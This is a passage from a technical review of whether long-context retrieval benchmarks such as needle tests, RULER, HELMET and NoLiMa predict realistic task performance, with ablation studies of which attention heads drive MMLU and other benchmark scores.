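*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduces a benchmark based on novels, gives three reasons why needle tests are a poor substitute for real tasks: the evidence is only as long and complex as the needle, the needle is easy to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and the task is artificial.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the artificial text, which can be any length and which models cannot have memorised, but makes the tasks harder. Some tasks add decoys, so that the text includes one "magic number" for "long-context" and another for "large-model". In others, the model has to find several numbers at once. In variable tracking, the text sets X1 to 12345, X2 to X1 and so on, and the model has to list every variable with that value. Other tasks include counting frequent words, as a stand-in for summarising, and answering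 questions about one paragraph among many irrelevant ones.

Nearly all of the 17 models that Hsieh and colleagues tested were almost perfect on the plain needle test, but their average scores on RULER's 13 tasks fell as the input grew. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-4's average fell from 96.6% to 81.2% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 96.5% to 66.6%. All the developers claimed that their models could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but at that length only ten models scored above 85.6%, the paper's threshold for satisfactory performance.

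The threshold is crude. At 32,000 tokens, Phi3-medium passed it with 86.8%, and a long-input version of Llama-3-70B just missed it with 85.4%. But at 128,000 tokens, the Llama model scored 72.1% and Phi3-medium scored 46.1%.

Copying sometimes caused failures. When Yi-34B had to find the most common words in a list of 128,000 tokens, it copied over 80% of its output from the worked example in the prompt. A component that copies well would not help with this task, and might make it harder.

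Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine whether RULER's variable tracking and word counting tasks predict performance on realistic tasks. They recommend RULER as a convenient check, not a replacement for more realistic tests.

### What benchmark papers usually leave out

Only 31.2% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The papers came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts coded them.

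About 78% of the papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61.2%, the ability was a composite of several others. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people coded (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement).

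Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. For questions about long reports, evaluators would report how often the model finds the right passage and how often it answers correctly. A reader could then see whether retrieval or reasoning limits a particular model, which the needle score alone cannot show.

### Needles and realistic tasks in HELMET

In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) made the comparison missing from RULER. They tested 59 models on seven categories of long-input task, including answering questions from retrieved passages, ranking passages by relevance, citing sources and summarising. For 35 models trained to follow instructions, they calculated rank correlations between scores on artificial and realistic tasks at 128,000 tokens.

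The plain needle test's correlation with each realistic category was at most 0.8, and the RULER average's was below 0.85. Yen and colleagues call the needle test's correlations weak. Even 0.8 is less impressive here because a high correlation is easier to get when some models in the sample can barely process the input. Most models scored either close to zero or 100% on the plain needle test, so it mainly separated working models from failing ones.

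The results of seven models at 128,000 tokens show how little it can add beyond that.

| Model | Plain needle test | Questions from retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Citing sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
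| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The five models with perfect needle scores scored from 5.9 to 50.0 on passage ranking. The two models with low needle scores were the best and the worst at ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro could evidently retrieve, since it scored 91.0 on HELMET's harder recall tasks and 94.4 on RULER at the same length. Its low needle score probably reflects something else, such as how it responded to that prompt.

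Yen and colleagues found that artificial tasks with decoys agreed better with realistic tasks than those without, and they chose HELMET's recall tasks partly for this reason. These recall tasks should therefore predict scores on other tasks better than retrieval tests without decoys do. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from HELMET's published scores, for all 22 models and for the 14 that scored above 80 on recall.

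| Rank correlation of recall with | All 22 models | 14 models above 80 on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from retrieved passages | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Ranking passages | 0.62 | −0.05 |
| Learning from many examples | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Among models that retrieve well, recall scores barely predict which ones rank passages well. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 14 models, but they matter because a buyer would usually be choosing among models that already retrieve well.

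The last row bears on the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In HELMET's version of in-context learning, the model sees many examples labelled with numbers instead of descriptive names, and has to classify a new one. Mistral-Nemo scored 84.0 on this and only 14.6 on recall, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 28.1 and 91.2, so a recall test is not a good measure of this ability. A model may manage with the nearest few examples, in which case failing to retrieve distant text need not hurt it much. Yen and colleagues also suspect that heavy training to follow instructions makes some models worse at learning from examples.

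Scores on answering questions from retrieved passages best predicted scores on other realistic tasks. Scores on HotpotQA, for example, had an almost linear relationship with scores on questions about novels. Yen and colleagues suggest that these tasks work well because the wrong passages are also relevant to the question, which makes them more distracting. But when Xiao and colleagues hid roughly half of the input from Llama-3-8B, its score on a different version of HotpotQA fell by only about one point. HotpotQA may therefore predict other scores partly because it measures what models learned in training.

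### Removing the shared words

Most of these tasks still let the model find the answer by looking for words from the question. *NoLiMa* (2025) argues that this is true of realistic benchmarks as well as needle tests, because a question about a document usually repeats some of its words. Its own needles share as few words as possible with the questions, as in the Yuki and Eiffel Tower example.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small open models on NoLiMa and on one of RULER's question-answering tasks, which takes its questions from an ordinary reading test.

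| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER questions | 86.4 | 77.0 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 17.2 | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER questions | 85.2 | 75.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 4.0 | 87% |

The two models are nearly equal on the RULER questions at 32,000 tokens, but Qwen2.5-7B scores about four times as high on NoLiMa. The table does not isolate the effect of removing words shared between question and text, because NoLiMa also requires the model to know facts such as where a landmark is. It does show that a model can lose most of its ability to answer NoLiMa questions at a length where it still answers RULER questions fairly well.

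This agrees with the ablation results of Gema and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-8B kept nearly three quarters of its NoLiMa score without its top 50 literal-copy heads.

### Several needles

A model can do well on one retrieval test and poorly on another that seems closely related. In *Needle Threading* (2024), models had to retrieve up to 25 values at once. GPT-4o was nearly perfect, while several other models fell below 20% as the input approached their maximum length. In *Sequential-NIAH* (2025), models had to extract several needles and give them in the right order. GPT-4o did poorly, and the best model, Gemini 1.5, reached 63.15%. GPT-4o's result on either test would have been a bad guide to its result on the other, apparently because putting events in order is a separate difficulty.

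These results are for models from 2024, and newer models may well do much better. The correlations in HELMET are also specific to the models tested. As more models pass the harder recall tasks, those tasks will stop distinguishing between models, just as the plain needle test did.

Developers have responded with harder tests. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) cites OpenAI's MRCR, which uses multiple needles, and Graphwalks, which requires several connected steps. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to a million characters and makes the model cite the needle that supports its answer. Some versions include a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, which helps distinguish a model that read the text from one that answered from memory.

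That paper's title suggests that models mainly fail to find the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests nearly the opposite in its title. Both papers could be right about different models and tasks, in which case a retrieval test would predict performance only where retrieval is the step most likely to fail.

### Recall tests for new architectures

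People who design alternatives to the transformer also rely on small retrieval tests, because they cannot afford to train a large model for every idea. In a common test called associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "fig 7, rust 2, pear 4" and then "rust", and has to answer "2". Hsieh and colleagues note that the needle test closely resembles this older task. Their version of the needle test with several questions has the same setup as the recall task in *Zoology*, a 2024 paper by Simran Arora and colleagues on recall in efficient language models.

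Induction heads perform a simple form of associative recall, and Olsson and colleagues proposed that they account for most in-context learning. This seems to be a reason to expect that an architecture that does well on a recall test will also learn well from its context. As with inferring reasoning ability from needle-in-a-haystack scores, a designer would still need to compare recall scores with other scores across architectures. Yin and Steinhardt's results make the inference from recall doubtful for few-shot learning, at least in larger transformers.

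Hsieh and colleagues tested two models without standard attention, RWKV-v5 and Mamba-2.8B. Both did much worse on RULER than Llama-2-7B at lengths up to 4,000 tokens. This is only weak evidence that such architectures are worse at recall, because Mamba-2.8B is less than half the size of Llama-2-7B, the models had different training, and RULER includes tasks other than recall.

An architecture can also pass a recall test for a reason that does not apply to real documents. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) tests a new design on RULER's simplest needle task, in which the haystack repeats the same five short sentences, such as "The grass is green" and "The sky is blue". The design stores what it has read in dictionaries. After a few repetitions, the filler no longer changes them, so adding more does not change the model's answer. A high score at 64,000 tokens is therefore no stronger evidence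 than the same score at a much shorter length. A novel of 64,000 tokens would keep adding new entries to the dictionaries.

### When model size explains the correlation

A strong correlation between two tests can also mislead, because larger models tend to do better at most things. Psychologists measuring anxiety and ambition in people don't have this problem, because people don't differ a hundredfold in their number of neurons.

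One way to correct for size is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would correlate among models of the same size:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AS r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_BS²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between tests A and B, and r_AS and r_BS are their correlations with model size. Suppose that size has a correlation of 0.9 with needle scores and 0.8 with reasoning scores, and that the two scores have a correlation of 0.72 with each other. The numerator is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so among models of equal size, needle scores would not help predict reasoning scores. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.85 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.50.

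The correction can remove too much. If larger models reason better partly because they retrieve better, some of the correlation it removes is a real effect of retrieval.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* deals with the same problem across many benchmarks. Psychologists often use latent factor models, which explain many scores by a few underlying abilities plus measurement error. When applied to language models, these produce one dominant factor that mostly tracks model size. Computer scientists have instead used scaling laws, which predict scores from model size or a few summary numbers but leave out measurement error.

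The study combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size affects its abilities, and these affect its scores, with some error. The data are scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, on subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The combined model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor model, on indices that penalise complexity, and no longer had the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on subtasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

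The result gives good reason to doubt any correlation between benchmarks that does not account for model size. It is not direct evidence about needle-in-a-haystack tests, because BIG-Bench Hard does not test long inputs. Better prediction also does not prove that the estimated abilities correspond to anything inside the models.

### Shared heads and correlated scores

Scores on two tasks can be nearly unrelated even when both tasks use the same heads, because heads that work in every model cannot explain why some models do better than others. For example, Zhao and colleagues' versions of Llama-3-8B could score quite differently on MuSiQue even when they used almost the same share of the right heads.

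Scores can also be strongly correlated when the tasks use different components. Masking 50 retrieval heads did not lower Mistral's MMLU score when the model answered directly, which suggests that task doesn't need them. But needle and MMLU scores could easily rise together across a group of models, because training larger models on better data tends to improve both.

Such a correlation is good enough for choosing among existing models of the same sort, but much less reliable for predicting what happens when someone changes a model. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, Ms-PoE, a technique for helping models use long inputs, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average NoLiMa score from 28.5 to 32.9 but lowered its average score on the RULER questions from 79.6 to 77.2. Both changes occurred at every length tested. A developer who used only one of the two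 tests would have missed either the improvement or the harm.

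## Auditing benchmarks by disabling model components

Correlations between benchmarks show which scores rise together, but not what a model needs to pass a particular test. *Benchmark Profiling* uses ablation to find that out for ten well-known benchmarks.

### Ten abilities and ten damaged models

The researchers defined ten abilities based on a theory of human intelligence, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning, long-term knowledge recall and contextual recall. For each ability, they had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For example, a contextual recall question might give a short passage about the Nile and the Tiber and ask which river the passage connects with Rome.

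They then estimated how much each weight in the model matters for each set of questions:

importance = |∂L/∂θ × θ|

where θ is the weight and L is the model's loss on the questions. The derivative gives the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1. Because of the absolute value, a weight whose removal would improve the answers can rank as high as one whose removal would make them worse.

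The researchers ranked only the weights in the feed-forward layers and set the top 1.024% to zero, which is about 58 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B. They had tried shares between 0.001% and 4.096% and chose the smallest that gave a clear effect. This produced ten damaged models, one for each ability, which they tested on every benchmark. They summarised each result with an Ability Impact Score:

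Ability Impact Score = (intact accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (intact accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, and a negative score means its accuracy rose. When the model has to write its own answer, accuracy from guessing counts as zero.

The next table applies the formula to the accuracies published for Llama-3.1-8B. NQ-Open consists of factual questions with short answers. The last two columns come from a side experiment that removed the top 1.024% of all weights, including those in the attention heads.

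| Weights removed | Benchmark | Intact accuracy | Feed-forward weights removed | Impact score | All types of weight removed | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual recall | GSM8K | 77.3 | 73.5 | 0.05 | 10.2 | 0.87 |
| Contextual recall | NQ-Open | 17.9 | 12.0 | 0.33 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| Quantitative reasoning | GSM8K | 77.3 | 74.2 | 0.04 | 9.0 | 0.88 |
| Quantitative reasoning | NQ-Open | 17.9 | 13.6 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.91 |

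*Benchmark Profiling* also prints a full table of scores for all ten abilities, which does not match the scores it gives elsewhere. For contextual recall, the full table gives 0.07 instead of 0.05 on GSM8K, and 0.09 instead of 0.33 on NQ-Open. The GSM8K figures are close to what the formula would give if guessing were right 25% of the time, but this does not explain the NQ-Open figures. The paper's main findings rely on the full table, so the mismatch makes them less certain.

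### What the researchers concluded

They found that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that labels like "math" and "logic" describe them poorly. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, removing the weights for long-term knowledge reduced performance the most, and quantitative reasoning tied for sixth among the ten abilities. On LogiQA, a logic test, temporal reasoning and commonsense reasoning had the highest scores (both 0.033), while deductive reasoning scored 0.019.

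Benchmarks with similar labels can also have different profiles. CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open are both considered tests of knowledge, but of the ten abilities, inductive reasoning scored highest on CommonsenseQA and lowest on NQ-Open. The two programming benchmarks were generally the most sensitive to the removals, with scores of up to 0.33 on HumanEval.

*Benchmark Profiling* also concludes that an irrelevant ability can hurt performance, because a few scores on LogiQA and WinoGrande (a test of what pronouns refer to) were negative. It describes the gain on LogiQA from disabling such an ability as 1 to 2 percentage points, but the most negative score in the table is −0.0098, which by the formula allows a gain of at most 0.7 points. On WinoGrande, the gain is at most 0.08 points. Differences this small could easily be noise.

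### Whether the weights fit their labels

To check the questions, ten volunteers each read 50 of them and chose the ability that each one tested. They picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time, ranging from 74% to 100% across abilities. This is good evidence of what people think the questions test, but not of what the selected weights do. To answer the question about the Tiber, a model also has to understand English, compare four options and pick one. The questions in all ten sets have four options, so weights that help with this format could rank highly for every ability.

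Researchers could also check how serious this problem is by removing an equal number of random feed-forward weights and by measuring how much the ten sets of weights overlap. Two random sets would share only about 1% of their weights. *Benchmark Profiling* mentions "distinct weight clusters" but does not seem to report either check. Li and Subramani used both kinds of check and found that circuits made of whole components had little specificity. If removing 58 million random weights also lowered Llama's GSM8K score by about four points, the score of 0.05 for contextual recall would give no information about recall.

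Some of the results look like general damage. On MBPP, the other programming benchmark, all ten scores lie between 0.09 and 0.13, so it hardly mattered which ability's weights the researchers removed. The standard version of NQ-Open gives the model a question without a passage, so there is nothing to recall from the context. Yet removing the contextual recall weights lowered the NQ-Open score far more, in relative terms, than the score on GSM8K, where the model has to use numbers from the problem. Removing the quantitative reasoning weights had the same pattern of effects. NQ-Open may be more sensitive to any damage, or the contextual recall and quantitative reasoning sets may share many weights.

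A larger problem for contextual recall is that the method leaves out the attention heads, where copying takes place. The researchers had a good reason to leave them out, because when they removed attention weights as well, the model wrote incoherent text, in one case repeating the same multiplication and division. But as a result, a low score for contextual recall does not show that a benchmark requires little copying. In another example, the model had lost only feed-forward weights and was asked how long someone walks in five days if she works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes every hour. It copied all the numbers correctly but combined them wrongly, getting 12,000 minutes instead of 200.

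The researchers also compared the profiles of three models, using a measure of similarity that ranges from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, and they took any value above 0.5 as a sign of broad agreement. This seems too generous. By their published formula, Llama's profiles for CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open, which they present as markedly different, have a similarity of about 0.75. (The formula uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Some common software returns its square root instead, and if the researchers used that, the figure would be about 0.50 and their agreement between models would be more impressive.)

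### Answer letters in Chinchilla

Another line of work examined what a model has to do to answer MMLU questions correctly. The questions cover 57 subjects, and people often treat the benchmark as a test of knowledge. But a model usually has to answer with a letter, so it must also identify which letter labels its chosen answer.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this step in Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models. They scored the models both by letter and by the text of the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% by letter, hardly better than guessing, and 32% by text, so it could apparently identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters. It also failed a test that required no knowledge, only picking the option that contained a given random token. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%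 by letter and 65% by text.

To see how the large model did this, Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each component directly raised the logit of the correct letter. Forty-five components, 32 of them attention heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they patched the activity of these components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

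Some attention heads, called correct-letter heads, attend to the letter of the right option and raise its logit when the model is about to answer. They depend on earlier heads that attend to the content of the right option and pass this information to the final position.

Lieberum and colleagues found only partial support for their hypothesis that the correct-letter heads identify something like "the third item in a list", whatever its label. They reduced the heads' attention to the few dimensions that mattered for A, B, C and D, then changed the labels to random capital letters. The simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. When the labels were numbers, Chinchilla did poorly at the task, and these heads did not seem to contribute. Performance on MMLU therefore seems to depend partly on abilities specific to a common way of labelling options.

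### Gather-and-aggregate heads

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) connected this step to retrieval. They wanted to explain why recurrent models such as Mamba often match transformers on knowledge tests but do worse on MMLU.

They describe a mechanism with two kinds of head. A gather head collects the content of each answer option at the line break that ends it. An aggregate head then attends from the end of the prompt to these line breaks, gives most weight to the one after the right option, and passes on the content stored there. The mechanism also applies to tasks other than multiple-choice questions. If the prompt is a list of pairs such as "scallops: 84" and the model must give the value for "scallops", gather heads can store each pair at its line break, and an aggregate head can retrieve the right one.

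Bick and colleagues located these heads in Llama-3.1-8B by removing layers from the end of the model until its MMLU score was about to collapse. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only one gather head and one aggregate head. This pruned model still scored 66.3%, but it scored 24.4% without the gather head and 25.6% without the aggregate head, which is no better than guessing. They also report that accuracy stayed the same when they restricted each head's attention to the positions its supposed role requires, which is better evidence of what the heads do than the drop in score alone.

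The pruned model scored about 39% on the paper's six "knowledge-focused" benchmarks with or without the two heads. But guessing would give about 33%, so removing the heads could lower the score by only about 6 points before it reached chance. The results for the full model are more convincing. Removing the 20 heads that mattered most for looking up pairs in a list lowered accuracy on MMLU from 68.1% to 38.1%, but lowered the average on the knowledge-focused benchmarks only from 68.5% to 64.8%. Applying the formula for the Ability Impact Score to these results gives about 0.70 and 0.11. A comparison with removing 20 random heads would make the case stronger.

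Accuracy on the same questions can also depend on these heads more in one format than in another. Removing 20 heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 54.9% to 47.3% on the regular version, which scores the text of each answer, and from 84.3% to 49.3% on a chat version, in which the model writes a reply. Because the questions are the same, a loss of knowledge cannot explain why the chat score fell so much more. The contrast is somewhat smaller after accounting for guessing, because the regular score started only 30 points above chance and lost about a quarter of that margin.

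### Which heads count as retrieval heads

These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who masked 50 retrieval heads in Mistral-7B without lowering its MMLU score for direct answers. The conflict may arise partly because they selected heads that copy words from a needle. Choosing the right letter is also a kind of retrieval, but a head that attends to a line break and passes on "B" does not count as copying. The two studies also used different models.

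Even within Bick and colleagues' work, which heads appear important depends on the test. In one experiment with lists of 20 pairs, removing the aggregate head found with MMLU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 85.6% to 62%, and removing the gather head lowered it to 76%. Yet neither head is among the top 50 in their main ranking, which also comes from lists of 20 pairs. Removing the last head in that ranking leaves accuracy at 90.5%, so the aggregate head should have ranked near the top. The two experiments probably scored answers differently. Bick and colleagues also found that adding a space at the end of the prompt made the effects of individual heads much harder to detect with short lists.

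The 20 heads removed from the full model do not seem to include the two from the pruned model. MMLU performance clearly depends on some heads that help look things up in a list, but we should not think of these heads as one fixed set.

### Adding a head instead of removing one

Bick and colleagues also ran an experiment in the opposite direction, training each layer of a recurrent model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting model scored 64% on the knowledge-focused benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Someone who used MMLU to measure knowledge would have concluded that the recurrent model had lost most of what Llama knew.

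They then replaced one recurrent layer at a time with the original. Most replacements had little effect or lowered the MMLU score, but replacing the layer that had the strongest aggregate heads raised it to 50%. Replacing only one head in that layer raised it to 44%, and replacing two raised it to 50%. This avoids the usual problem with ablation, because general damage to a model can lower its score but is unlikely to raise it.

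Bick and colleagues found a related result in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid model with mostly recurrent layers and a few attention layers. When they prevented nine attention heads from aggregating at the final position, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on the knowledge-focused benchmarks stayed at about 70%. Purely recurrent models seem to spread this aggregation over more heads. In one of them, removing 30 heads lowered MMLU accuracy by less than three points. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) builds on this work by using the effects of removing individual heads to design hybrid models.

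### Retrieval is not all that MMLU requires

Bick and colleagues conclude that retrieval ability mainly determines MMLU scores and that a model can do well on the benchmark with limited knowledge. The first claim is plausible for comparisons between transformers and recurrent models with similar amounts of knowledge. The second is doubtful, because an aggregate head can find the letter of the right option only if something in the model has already indicated which option is right. A model that gets 66% on questions from 57 subjects must contain a good deal of knowledge, even if many of its layers have been removed.

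The pruned model may have scored low on the other benchmarks for another reason. Those benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model gives to whole answers, and the missing layers may have been necessary for predicting ordinary text. If so, the model still had much of the knowledge but could no longer express it in that format. Bick and colleagues could test this by giving the pruned model the same benchmark questions with lettered options. If it did well, their knowledge-focused benchmarks would also have an unintended requirement, the ability to predict ordinary text.

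### Unintended and intended requirements

Localisation seems better at finding an unintended requirement of a benchmark than at confirming the intended one. A researcher can seriously challenge the claim that MMLU measures knowledge with one example in which the score changes a lot while knowledge stays about the same. The recurrent model with one replaced head is close to such an example. On the causal account of validity, it means that something other than knowledge also causes the scores to vary.

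Supporting the claim takes much more evidence. The researcher would have to show that the important components store or use knowledge, rather than just help with something every test requires. They would also have to rule out other large influences on the score and check that differences between models' scores come from differences in knowledge. Failing to find another influence in one model is weak evidence that none exists, because other components can compensate for a disabled one (self-repair) and hide its importance.

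An unintended requirement does not always matter. Answer letters, like retrieval, affect a ranking only if some of the models handle them badly. This is likely when we compare small models with large ones, or recurrent models with transformers.

Researchers can also discover such requirements without looking inside a model. Lieberum and colleagues noticed the problem with letters by scoring the same answers in two ways, which takes much less work than finding heads. Localisation can then help to establish the cause. Replacing one head could recover a third of the recurrent model's deficit on MMLU, which scoring by text alone would not have shown.

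If a reasoning benchmark depends on retrieval heads, that can therefore count against the benchmark rather than in favour of the needle test. When Bick and colleagues removed 20 heads from Llama-3.1-8B, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 27.3% to 9.4%. This is better evidence that GSM8K, at least as they ran it, partly measures retrieval than that retrieval tests measure mathematical reasoning. Their intact model scored 50 points lower than the same model did in *Benchmark Profiling*, so the prompt or the scoring must have made a large difference before they removed any heads.
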